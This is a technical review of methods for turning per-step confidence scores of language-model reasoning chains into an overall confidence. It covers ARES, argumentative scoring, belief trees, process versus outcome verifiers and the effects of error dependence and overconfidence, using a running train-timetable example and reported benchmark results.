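where s is the probability that the assumptions prove the claim or a contradiction, and k is the probability that they prove a contradiction. Suppose the only derivation of the holiday timetable has a probability of 0.80, and a station notice with a reliability of 0.70 announces ordinary service. They contradict each other with probability 0.56, so the support for the holiday timetable is (0.80 − 0.56) / 0.44 = 0.55. The whole chain gets 0.44.

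Dempster's rule gives the same result. Kohlas and Monney place their theory within Dempster's original scheme, so the degree of support is a belief function. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) describes their later "theory of hints" as the most developed form of that scheme and likens it to theories of the probability of provability.

A conclusion can have a high probability of being provable but a low probability of being true. In Kohlas and Monney's example, a burglar alarm works with probability 0.95 and has a 0.01 chance of meeting some other trigger, such as an earthquake. When the alarm sounds, the rules prove a burglary unless another trigger is present, so the degree of support for a burglary is 0.99. But if burglars come on only one night in 10,000, and a broken alarm stays silent, there is a burglary in only about 1% of cases where the alarm sounds. Adding the rarity of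 burglaries as another assumption lowers the support to 0.01. The theory can therefore handle base rates, but only if someone includes them.

With s assumptions, these systems have 2^s combinations to check, though Kohlas and Monney reduce the work by searching for the smallest sets of assumptions that prove a claim. The systems also need the reasoning in logical form, and translating a model's ordinary prose into rules is a harder problem. Recent methods mostly avoid it by asking a language model to judge the links directly.

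### Sampling the earlier steps: ARES

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES). ARES divides the text into base claims, which come with the question, and derived claims, which the model adds. An entailment model, usually a prompted language model, estimates the probability that a set of premises supports a claim.

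In each run, ARES first keeps or drops each base claim at random, according to a given probability that the claim is sound. The entailment model then scores the first derived claim using only the base claims kept. ARES keeps that derived claim with a probability equal to its score, then scores the next one using only the claims kept so far. A claim's final score is its average entailment score over many runs.

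In the train example, steps 1 to 4 are mostly facts and interpretations, so ARES could treat them as base claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.80. One run might keep the first three and drop the fourth, the holiday timetable. Step 5 relies on that timetable, so it should score 0 in that run. In a run that keeps all four, it scores 0.95. Over many runs, its average score approaches 0.64, the same as the product. Like a forecast, this score already reflects doubts about the earlier steps, so an overseer shouldn't multiply it by their scores.

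ARES comes with a guarantee about the number of runs. For m derived claims, if the number of runs N is at least

ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within ε of the value that unlimited runs would give. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance of a large error in any one average, then adds up those chances across the m claims. With ε and δ both at 0.1, ten derived claims need 265 runs and 100 claims need 381, so length adds little. Precision is expensive, because reducing ε to 0.01 takes 100 times as many runs.

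This guarantee covers only sampling error. Suppose the entailment model wrongly gives step 5 a score of 0.50 when the holiday timetable is the only missing premise. The average would then approach 0.73 instead of 0.64, and the guarantee would still hold, but for the wrong number. You et al. acknowledge that ARES depends on the quality of the entailment model. In one version, that model chooses among seven labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely", which they convert to numbers from 1 to 0. "Likely" becomes 0.8, and "very likely" becomes certainty. The numbers are a convention, so an overseer shouldn't read the scores as measured frequencies.

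You et al. compared ARES with several other ways of finding unsound steps. One baseline judged each step using all earlier claims, including wrong ones. Another, the whole-chain judge, read the entire chain and scored all the steps together. It still scores steps, so it isn't an end-to-end judgment. The table gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights the sound and unsound classes equally.

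| Test and entailment model | ARES | All earlier claims | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| ClaimTrees, GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| ClaimTrees, Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.480 | 0.502 |
| CaptainCookRecipes, GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |
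| CaptainCookRecipes, Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.366 |

The clearest gains are on ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, which You and colleagues built to contain errors that spread to later steps. In one ClaimTrees example, the chain uses a rule that doesn't exist to derive the symbol SG, then correctly applies a real rule to SG. A judge that accepts all earlier claims scores the last step 1, whereas ARES drops the false claim and scores the last step 0. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES kept an F1 score of at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.30 and 0.40.

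The results on PRMBench, a test of mathematical reasoning, are much less favourable to ARES. The whole-chain judge did about as well as ARES with GPT-4o-mini and better with Qwen3-4B. On DeltaBench, which has very long chains, the judge did badly with GPT-4o-mini. You et al. suggest that the length of the chains caused this, and they also found that the judge sometimes returned the wrong number of scores. Judging each step against all earlier claims came close to ARES on DeltaBench, which they attribute to how few errors spread to later steps in naturally occurring data. That explanation fits the finding of Lee et al. that only about a fifth of faulty steps fed into the final answer.

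ARES can also use a process verifier as its entailment model. Compared with using one Qwen verifier directly, this raised F1 on ten-step ClaimTrees from 0.594 to 0.733, but lowered it slightly on PRMBench, from 0.749 to 0.736, and on the recipes, from 0.552 to 0.543.

In tests of picking the correct solution from a pair, ARES's final-step score was right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for the whole-chain judge. Random choice would be right half the time, so the judge's low figure probably reflects ties counted as failures. When each method used its average step score instead, ARES was right 73% of the time and the method that accepts all earlier claims 79%, a difference that could easily be chance. These tests support using ARES to trace spreading errors, but they don't measure calibration.

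### Weighing arguments for and against

ARES has no attack links. A later claim that contradicts an earlier one can fail to follow from it, but it can't lower the earlier claim's score. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that includes attacks. A model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes arguments for and against each of those. The model then scores every argument, and a fixed formula calculates the strength of the original claim.

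The main formula, called DF-QuAD, first combines the supporters' strengths into v_s = 1 − (1 − v_1)(1 − v_2)…, and the attackers' strengths into v_a in the same way. If the claim's own starting score is v_0, its strength is

v_0 + (1 − v_0)(v_s − v_a) if v_s ≥ v_a,

v_0 − v_0(v_a − v_s) if v_a > v_s.

In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking argument scores 0.70, which moves the claim from a neutral starting score of 0.5 to 0.575. Freedman and colleagues count any claim above 0.5 as true.

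DF-QuAD is one of several gradual scoring functions, which turn the strengths of supporters and attackers into a number. The next table compares its score for step 4 with the probability of a proof, starting from a confidence of 0.80. The objection to step 4 is evidence that an ordinary timetable applies instead. Brackets show the resulting confidence in the whole train chain.

| Additional argument about step 4 | Probability of a proof | DF-QuAD |
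|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 (0.64) | 0.80 (0.64) |
| Independent support at 0.70 | 0.94 (0.76) | 0.94 (0.76) |
| Objection at 0.70 | 0.55 (0.44) | 0.24 (0.19) |
| Both | 0.82 (0.66) | 0.80 (0.64) |

The methods agree about support but differ greatly about the objection. DF-QuAD's 0.24 would be the right probability of a proof if the objection only discredited the calendar and gave no evidence for an ordinary timetable. The formula doesn't distinguish this kind of objection from one that does give such evidence.

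It also assumes that arguments on the same side are independent. Ten weak supporting arguments at 0.20 each would raise a claim from 0.50 to 0.95, even if they all made the same point in different words. Freedman and colleagues limit this risk by generating equal numbers of arguments on each side. But their graphs are trees in which every argument has only one path to the claim, so they can't represent two arguments that share a premise.

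Freedman and colleagues emphasise that people can correct the result. DF-QuAD guarantees that raising the score of an argument that favours the claim won't lower the claim's strength. In one example, the method wrongly rejected a claim because an attacking argument scored 0.90. Lowering that score to 0.50, because the argument contained a fallacy, corrected the verdict. The guarantee covers only the direction of the change, so a mistaken correction can move the result the wrong way.

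Accuracy was roughly the same as with simpler methods. The table shows the share of correct verdicts with one argument on each side. Each dataset has 500 claims, half of them true.

| Claims and model | Direct question | Reasoning in steps first | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, starting from model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
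| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Accuracy was lower in every row when the claim started at 0.5 than when it started at the model's own score, so the argument graph worked best when it adjusted a direct judgment of the claim. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.80 with a second layer of arguments.

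Two later evaluations examined whether the method's inputs and outputs make sense as probabilities. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared ways of scoring the arguments. Asking the model for a confidence gave the highest accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings, and was never significantly worse than the best method. The alternatives sampled ten responses and measured how much they varied in meaning or contradicted each other. Zhou and colleagues had to rescale those measurements to fit between 0 and 1, which may have put these alternatives at a disadvantage. They also used fairly small models and ran each experiment only once.

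The other evaluation, Freedman and Toni's (2025) *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested coherence using negated, more specific and more general versions of claims whose truth was uncertain. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but on average across seven models, the sum was off by more than 0.10 for 72% of claims with direct questions and 71% with argumentative models. A more specific claim should be less likely than the original, but both methods gave it a lower probability only 58% of the time, on a somewhat strict test that counted equal probabilities as failures. Arguing both sides did little to make the probabilities coherent.

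### Belief trees

The methods so far mostly treat a model's confidence as accurate once it enters the graph. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, instead treat each confidence as evidence with a known error rate. To check a statement, they have a model generate related statements in three ways: splitting it into parts, writing premises that support or contradict it, and proposing corrections. The original statement is true exactly when all its parts are. For the premises and corrections, a separate model decides whether each one implies, contradicts or is equivalent to the original.

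Each statement then has a hidden truth value and an observed confidence score. Hou and colleagues estimated how the two are related from labelled biography sentences. The score was at least 0.90 for 65% of true statements and 32% of false ones. Starting from even odds, a score of 0.95 therefore implies only a 67% chance that the statement is true. Scores from 0.70 up to 0.90 were more common for false statements (13%) than for true ones (8%), so a score of 0.80 for the holiday timetable, again from even odds, would make it only 38% likely to apply. These rates come from one model and one kind of text, so they wouldn't carry over directly to train timetables.

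Related statements can then correct the first score. Suppose the model gives 0.05 to the claim that the ordinary timetable applies that day, which contradicts the holiday timetable. If the holiday claim is true, the ordinary-timetable claim must be false, and the chance of such a low score is 0.30. If the holiday claim is false, Hou and colleagues' default assumption makes the other claim equally likely to be true or false, and the chance of the low score is 0.21. The evidence raises the probability of the holiday timetable from 0.38 to

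(0.08 × 0.30) / (0.08 × 0.30 + 0.13 × 0.21) = 0.47.

For larger trees, the same calculation starts at the outermost statements and works inward.

With GPT-3.5 on FELM-Science, a collection of scientific statements, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.791. A version of SelfCheckGPT, which samples further answers and looks for inconsistencies, reached 0.774. On biographies, SelfCheckGPT did better, with 0.826 against 0.807 for the full method. The FELM-Science results also varied greatly with how the tree was built.

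| Method on FELM-Science | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One direct judgment of the statement | 0.755 |
| Tree made only by splitting into parts | 0.679 |
| Tree made only of supporting and contradicting premises | 0.702 |
| Tree made only of proposed corrections | 0.774 |
| Tree using all three | 0.791 |

Splitting a statement into parts and combining their scores was considerably worse than a single judgment, possibly because every extra score is another chance for the model to be wrong and the parts add little information. Corrections helped more, perhaps because they draw out alternatives that the first judgment overlooked. Hou and colleagues tested statements, which are usually shorter than reasoning chains, but their result is a reason not to assume that a more detailed graph gives a better overall confidence.

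### Cost and missing objections

All three language-model methods need far more computation than a single judgment. With its usual settings, ARES could require 265 entailment judgments for each step of a ten-step chain, but it reuses results when premises recur and in practice needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number. You and colleagues found that using 17 runs instead of 265 hardly changed the results on ClaimTrees and the recipes, though F1 on PRMBench fell from 0.640 to 0.595. A two-layer argumentative model has to write six arguments and score seven claims. Belief trees grow exponentially with depth, and Hou and colleagues stopped at two levels.

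More computation doesn't ensure that the graph contains the objection that matters. If a model misreads the travel date while solving the problem, it may misread it again when asked to argue against its answer. Asking for one attack on every claim can also produce weak objections to sound claims. Freedman and colleagues let the model give no argument when it finds none convincing, but this still relies on the same model's judgment.

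One remedy is to take the arguments from another source. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) builds general argument graphs from policy documents, one for each possible decision, and applies them to individual cases. A person who finds a missing objection can add it to the general graph, so the correction carries over to later cases. This suits repeated decisions under written rules better than open-ended reasoning, where each chain may need a new graph.

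An overseer can also allow for objections that nobody has found. If there is a 10% chance that such an objection would defeat the train chain, independent of the other doubts, the confidence falls from 0.76 to 0.68. The overseer has to estimate that 10% from experience with similar chains, because the graph contains only objections someone has already thought of.

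## Judging the whole solution at once

All the rules so far combine numbers attached to steps or claims. An end-to-end judgment does without them.

An ideal reader of the whole text can't do worse than a formula. A verifier calculates its step scores from the text, so a judge who has the text has everything behind those scores. Let c be the probability that the answer is right given the full text, and let g be any number calculated from the step scores. Then

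expected Brier score of g = expected Brier score of c + average of (c − g)².

The last term can never improve the score, so no formula over step scores can do better than c. But c is what an ideal judge would report, and real judges misread, lose track and guess. In practice, judging the whole solution works better only if these errors are smaller than the errors that build up from combining step scores.

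### Corrections, idle steps and omissions

Suppose the model in the train example first reads the wrong column and gives the ordinary departure as 14:25, then corrects it to 14:10. A process verifier rightly scores the misreading at 0.05. If the other steps keep their confidences, the product falls from 0.64 to 0.03. Applying the recovery rate of 0.22 from the physics solutions raises the estimate to 0.24, but that rate is an average over chains that fixed their errors and chains that didn't. A judge who reads the whole solution sees that this chain fixed its error and can restore the estimate to 0.64.

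Some process verifiers, such as the one in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, are defined so that a solution can't recover from a wrong step. If the overall confidence is meant to predict whether the final answer is right, these verifiers raise a false alarm every time a solution corrects an error and reaches the right answer.

Forecast labels have the opposite problem, because they can mark a wrong step as correct if the model later repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by having a language model read the step together with the reasoning that follows, and mark the step incorrect if that reasoning had to fix a fundamental flaw in it. Labeling even one step reliably may therefore require reading the rest of the solution.

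Idle steps are easier to handle than missing ones. An argument graph can leave out an idle step, such as the one about the train's dining car, if the graph's links are correct, but a missing step has no score. In an example from *R-PRM* (2025), a solution that should have tested numbers in ascending order skipped 19 and went on to 23. Two process verifiers scored the step for 23 at 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM, which writes out an analysis before scoring, tested 19 itself and gave the step 0.05. R-PRM is also a process verifier, so step scoring can catch an omission if the verifier checks for what should have come before.

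A judge of the whole solution can also test the answer directly. Substituting the answer back into the original equation may show that the answer is wrong, even if every line of the derivation looked fine.

### How bias and noise add up

Multiplying scores adds their logarithms, so errors in the logarithms add up as well. Suppose each step's score is 2% too low on average and also has random noise of about 5%, independent of the noise in other steps. Over n steps, the bias in the logarithm grows to 0.02n. The noise grows only to 0.05√n, because independent errors partly cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the logarithm of the product is

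√[(0.02n)² + 0.05²n].

| Steps | Effect of bias on the product | Noise in the logarithm | Total error in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | × 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 12 | × 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 20 | × 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 100 | × 0.14 | 0.50 | 2.06 |

An end-to-end judge might have no bias but much more noise, with a typical error of 0.30 in the logarithm, or a factor of about 1.35, at any chain length. The product would then be more accurate for chains of up to 12 steps, and the single judgment for longer ones. An overseer with enough past results could estimate the product's bias and remove it. With only the noise left, the product would be more accurate until the chain reached 36 steps.

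This calculation understates the product's error in two ways. If a verifier is too lenient on every step of an unfamiliar problem, its errors on that problem add up like a bias, even if they average out over many problems. Noise can also become bias near the top of the scale, since a step that deserves 0.99 can get a score 0.05 too low but not 0.05 too high.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, prove a more general version. If Δ is the error in the logarithm of a process verifier's overall score for a chain of T steps, then

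expected value of Δ² ≥ (σ² − 2γ)T,

where σ² is the minimum noise variance at each step and γ limits how far errors at different steps can cancel. The corresponding bound for an outcome verifier doesn't grow with length.

That contrast depends heavily on the proof's assumption that the noise in a single judgment stays within a fixed limit however long the chain is. A judge reading hundreds of steps may well lose track of the reasoning. The theorem also concerns products of step scores, but one of the two process verifiers in the paper's experiments used the lowest step score.

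### What research on human judges found

Decision analysts have long asked whether people judge better when they break a question into parts. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression for the random error in a probability built from component judgments and compared it with the error in a direct judgment. They found that whether decomposition reduces the error depends on the components.

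How the parts are combined also matters. Suppose every probability a person states has independent noise of the same size, whether for a part or the whole. Someone could estimate the chance that a train is late by judging the chances for wet and dry days separately and averaging them. If it rains half the time and the two chances are 0.7 and 0.3, the result has about 19% less noise than a direct estimate. Multiplying the five steps of the train example gives about 58% more noise than a direct estimate. To match the direct estimate, the person would have to judge each step with about 37% less noise than the whole.

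Some of the favourable evidence comes from a study of the first kind of decomposition, *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996). Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or through probabilities conditional on a related event. The study found that the conditional method was more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, studied how decomposition affects accuracy and calibration when people state whole probability distributions.

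Multiplying estimates of parts has had mixed results. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people. People either guessed a quantity directly or estimated several parts, which were then multiplied. The table shows the typical factor by which people missed the true value for six of the ten quantities.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Product of parts |
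|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Multiplying estimates of the parts helped with five of the six very large quantities and hurt with three of the four smaller ones. It did badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people disagreed as much about each part as about the total. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend decomposing only when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

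These were quantities, not probabilities, so the results apply only loosely to reasoning chains. But they suggest that the case for step scores is strongest when a judge can check each step with confidence but has little idea whether the whole solution is right. That might be true of a long calculation, though probably not of a short argument with a familiar conclusion.

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an online review, points out that several of the successful experiments broke time series into trends and seasonal effects, which is quite different from multiplying probabilities. A reader adds in a comment that people who have to decompose a question also spend longer thinking about it. Tests of language models have the same problem, because a verifier that writes a paragraph on every step uses far more computation than one that produces a single number.

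### Mathematics, where step scoring did well

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comparison of outcome and process verifiers. It used both to choose among solutions to grade-school problems and found little difference in how often the chosen answer was correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that the chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome verifier and 14.1% with the process verifier. Reasoning errors were 4.4% with the outcome verifier and 3.5% with the process verifier. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome labels are efficient when only the answer matters, and that process feedback is worth having when the reasoning matters.

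Lightman and colleagues found a much larger gap on harder problems. Multiplying their process verifier's step scores gave a success rate of 78.2%, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier. The process verifier also led on recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, 72.9% to 63.8%.

The two verifiers were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test with smaller models. Their large process verifier labelled the solutions in place of humans, and the small verifiers were all trained on the same solutions. Verifiers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels with every amount of training data. This held even when the outcome labels came from the large verifier, which could reject a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

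Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the information in the labels. An outcome label shows only that a solution failed, so the verifier has to infer where. This is a good reason to train on step labels, but it doesn't establish that multiplying step scores is the best way to use the trained verifier, which could still give a single judgment of the whole solution.

Later experiments in mathematics mostly gave similar results. In one set that Liu and colleagues cite, process verifiers did better by 4.1, 2.3 and 1.7 percentage points on solutions from three different models.

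### Fourteen subjects, where it did not

Lee and colleagues tested whether this advantage extends beyond mathematics. They trained four kinds of verifier on the same underlying models. Two gave scores directly, one scoring each step and the other scoring the whole solution. The other two wrote out a check of the solution first. One of these gave a verdict on each step, stopped at the first error, and approved the solution only if it found none. The other gave one verdict at the end.

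In mathematics, the results largely matched earlier work. Among the verifiers that gave scores directly, the process verifier beat the outcome verifier. The writing verifiers did better still, and their outcome version was slightly better than their process version at choosing among solutions.

The results were different on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, history, health and engineering. The verifiers chose among solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The writing outcome verifier was the best overall, the two direct scorers were about equal, and the writing process verifier was not competitive. The same pattern appeared with solutions from four other models.

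Lee and colleagues blame self-correction, length and label noise. They looked at the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Process verifiers did particularly badly on these, and larger process verifiers did worse than smaller ones. Outcome verifiers improved with size, even though in mathematics they too were trained on labels that counted any wrong step as a failure.

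This test favours lenient verifiers, because every solution in it has a right answer and a verifier that approved everything would pass. To check whether the outcome verifiers had simply memorised answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the final step unchanged. These verifiers' performance fell sharply, so they were using the reasoning as well as the answer.

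The evidence on length is weaker. For each subject, Lee and colleagues compared a verifier's gain over choosing the most common answer with the average number of steps in the solutions and with how much solution lengths differed between the verifier's training data and the test.

| Verifier | Correlation of gain with number of steps | Correlation of gain with mismatch in lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Process, direct score | −0.06 | 0.05 |
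| Process, written check | −0.61 | −0.63 |
| Outcome, direct score | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Outcome, written check | 0.40 | 0.08 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.53 to be unlikely by chance, and only the writing process verifier's correlation is that strong. For the direct process scorer, gain and length are almost unrelated across subjects, although its verdicts on individual solutions got worse as solutions got longer.

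The second column suggests a more mundane explanation for the worst verifier's results. Lee and colleagues trained it only on written checks whose step verdicts all matched the labels, and long solutions rarely passed this filter. This left the process version with 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the outcome version, and the process examples were much shorter than the test solutions. Selecting examples better might therefore close part of the gap.

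Label noise matters because people labelled the steps in mathematics, but a language model labelled them in the other subjects. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels, the direct process scorer got much worse. The writing process verifier held up well, so label noise can't easily explain why this verifier did worst across the 14 subjects.

The winning verifier was prompted to check correctness step by step before answering yes or no. Its confidence was the average probability of "yes" over ten such checks, with no formula for combining the steps. Its success is evidence against mechanical combination, but little evidence against examining steps. Lee and colleagues recommend direct step scores for short solutions with clean labels when speed matters, and the writing outcome verifier for long solutions or mixed subjects.

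### Other recent comparisons

Some newer results favour judging steps separately. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times and used the majority verdict on each step as a training label. A verifier trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 66.6 from voting only on the overall verdict.

Rahman and colleagues then used a version of the verifier that explains each verdict to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers against a key. The reward was the verifier's final yes or no on the whole solution, which it gave after judging the steps. The best verifier of Lee and colleagues also examined the steps before judging the whole.

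*PRIME* (2026) also reports gains from checking the reasoning during training. Adding this check to a reward for correct answers raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The paper's explanation is that rewarding only correct answers also rewards lucky guesses.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, describe a training experiment in which rewards from a process verifier alone led to collapse, and multiplying them by an outcome score brought only small, inconsistent gains. They consider it unsettled whether training needs process verifiers at all. As *VeriGate* (2026) notes, outcome rewards are reliable when the checker is trustworthy, and in training the checker usually has the right answer to compare against. An overseer's end-to-end judge has no such answer and can be as biased or miscalibrated as any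 process verifier.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used the same verifier to choose an agent's next action and to choose among finished solutions, and results improved in both roles. When the verifier chose among finished solutions, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 90.0% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 23.5% to 33.0% on a software-repair test. The step and whole-solution tests used different tasks, so we can't tell from them which role suits the verifier better.

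### The reply from step scoring

Defenders of step scores can answer that a judge of the whole solution is easier to persuade. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training on human preferences made models more persuasive, so human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. A confident summary at the end of a solution may have a similar effect on a model acting as judge. Scoring steps one at a time at least makes the judge examine the weak part before reaching a verdict.

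In a related result, Rahman and colleagues found that a verifier shown the correct answer tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that got the answer right and reject sound steps in solutions that got it wrong. An end-to-end judge could make the same mistake if it has already judged the answer right or wrong. Majority votes on each step separately matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

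Still, a fluent step can mislead too, as the scores of 0.99 and 0.86 after the skipped number show.

The other objection is that a single number doesn't show where the fault is. If an end-to-end judge gives the train chain 0.64, the overseer knows to be careful but not what to check, whereas the step scores point to the holiday timetable. Reading an outcome verifier's score after each step is a poor substitute for step scores. In two case studies by Zhang and colleagues, who built the verifier based on conditional step confidences, an outcome verifier's scores fluctuated and were a poor match for the correctness of the steps.

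A judge that writes out its reasons can point to an error as well as give a verdict, but the verdict is more reliable. On the physics solutions, physicists and debating models agreed far more often about the answer than about the first wrong step.

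## How dependent step errors are and how far step scores are off

Whether multiplying step scores works as well as a single judgment depends on how correlated the errors in different steps are and how far each score is from the actual success rate of such steps. Lin and colleagues separate these two effects mathematically and measure both. Dependence between errors usually makes the product too low, while overconfident scores make it too high.

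### How dependence changes the product

Suppose for now that the marginal step confidences p_1 to p_n are exactly right. Let q_t be the conditional confidence in step t, so q_1 = p_1, and let R be the true probability that all n steps are sound. By the chain rule, R is the product of the q's. The gap between R and the product of the p's is

R − p_1 p_2 … p_n = the sum, for k from 2 to n, of (q_1 … q_(k−1)) × (q_k − p_k) × (p_(k+1) … p_n).

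To derive this, replace each p with its q, one at a time from the left, and add up the changes. Each difference q_k − p_k depends on how closely step k is tied to what came before:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_(k−1)) / R_(k−1)).

Here R_(k−1) is the probability that all steps before k are sound. The coupling coefficient ρ_k is the correlation between whether step k is sound and whether all earlier steps are sound. A positive ρ_k means step k is more likely to be sound if all earlier steps are.

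Take steps 2, 4 and 5 of the train example as a three-step chain. As before, the model gets the departure time and the holiday timetable from one web page, and both are right with probability 0.80. Suppose also that the last step is sound 95% of the time overall, but 98% of the time when both earlier facts are right.

| Step | Marginal p | Conditional q | Coupling ρ | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
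| Departure time | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Holiday timetable | 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.67 | 0.90 × 0.089 × 0.95 = 0.076 |
| Arrival time | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.024 |

The marginals multiply to 0.684, but the true probability is 0.784. The two contributions add up to the missing 0.100.

The same coupling matters more in a long chain. When the earlier steps are all sound with probability 0.80, the last square root in the formula is 0.5. After 19 steps at 0.90 each, that probability falls to 0.135 and the square root rises to 2.5. Lin and colleagues also give an upper limit on the gap, the sum of the absolute differences between q_k and p_k. In the three-step case it is 0.12, close to the actual gap. For 20 steps at 0.90, a constant coupling of about 0.13 pushes the limit above 1, where it no longer constrains the gap. The exact formula still holds, but estimating q_20 requires runs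 whose first 19 steps are all sound, which would be about 135 in every 1,000.

If the average number of failed steps stays the same, positively correlated errors make success more common than the product predicts, because failures cluster in some runs and leave more runs with none. Two steps that each fail 10% of the time, and always together, both succeed 90% of the time, compared with 81% if they were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that positive correlation makes success rarer than the product predicts. Its derivation starts from the correct observation that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but its formula caps success in this example at 75%.

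One error often does lead to others, so the idea behind the mistake is reasonable. Those later errors lower the marginal success rates of later steps, but they can't make an error-free run less likely, because such a run has no first error to cause them.

### Overconfident scores and the chained questions

In practice an overseer multiplies the reported scores c_1 to c_n, which may differ from the true marginals. The error in the result is then

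product of the c's − R = (product of the c's − product of the p's) − (R − product of the p's).

If the model reports 0.97, 0.92 and 0.99 for the three steps above, the product is 0.88. Overconfidence raises the product by 0.20 and ignoring dependence lowers it by 0.10, so it is 0.10 too high. Positive dependence alone cannot make the product too high, so an overseer who finds products far above success rates should suspect that the step scores are too high.

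Lin and colleagues tested this with chains of four unrelated questions, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model answered the four questions either in one conversation or in four separate ones, with 150 chains in each condition. A chain succeeded if all four answers were right.

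| Questions | Single answers right | All four right | Calibration error of the product | Correlation of errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one conversation | 78.2% | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| GSM8K, separate | 79.2% | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, one conversation | 74.0% | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, separate | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

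The model's stated confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98, well above its accuracy. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, and multiplying the scores raised it to 0.36 to 0.53 for chains. In the GSM8K chains answered in one conversation, the true accuracies multiply to 0.372, the actual success rate was 0.420, and the reported scores multiplied to 0.840 on average. Overconfidence therefore raised the product by 0.468, and dependence between steps offset only 0.048 of that by raising the success rate.

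A logistic regression on simple summaries of the four scores, such as their mean and minimum, cut the calibration error for chains to between 0.04 and 0.18. The regression did not account for dependence, so this improvement is further evidence that the scores were the main problem.

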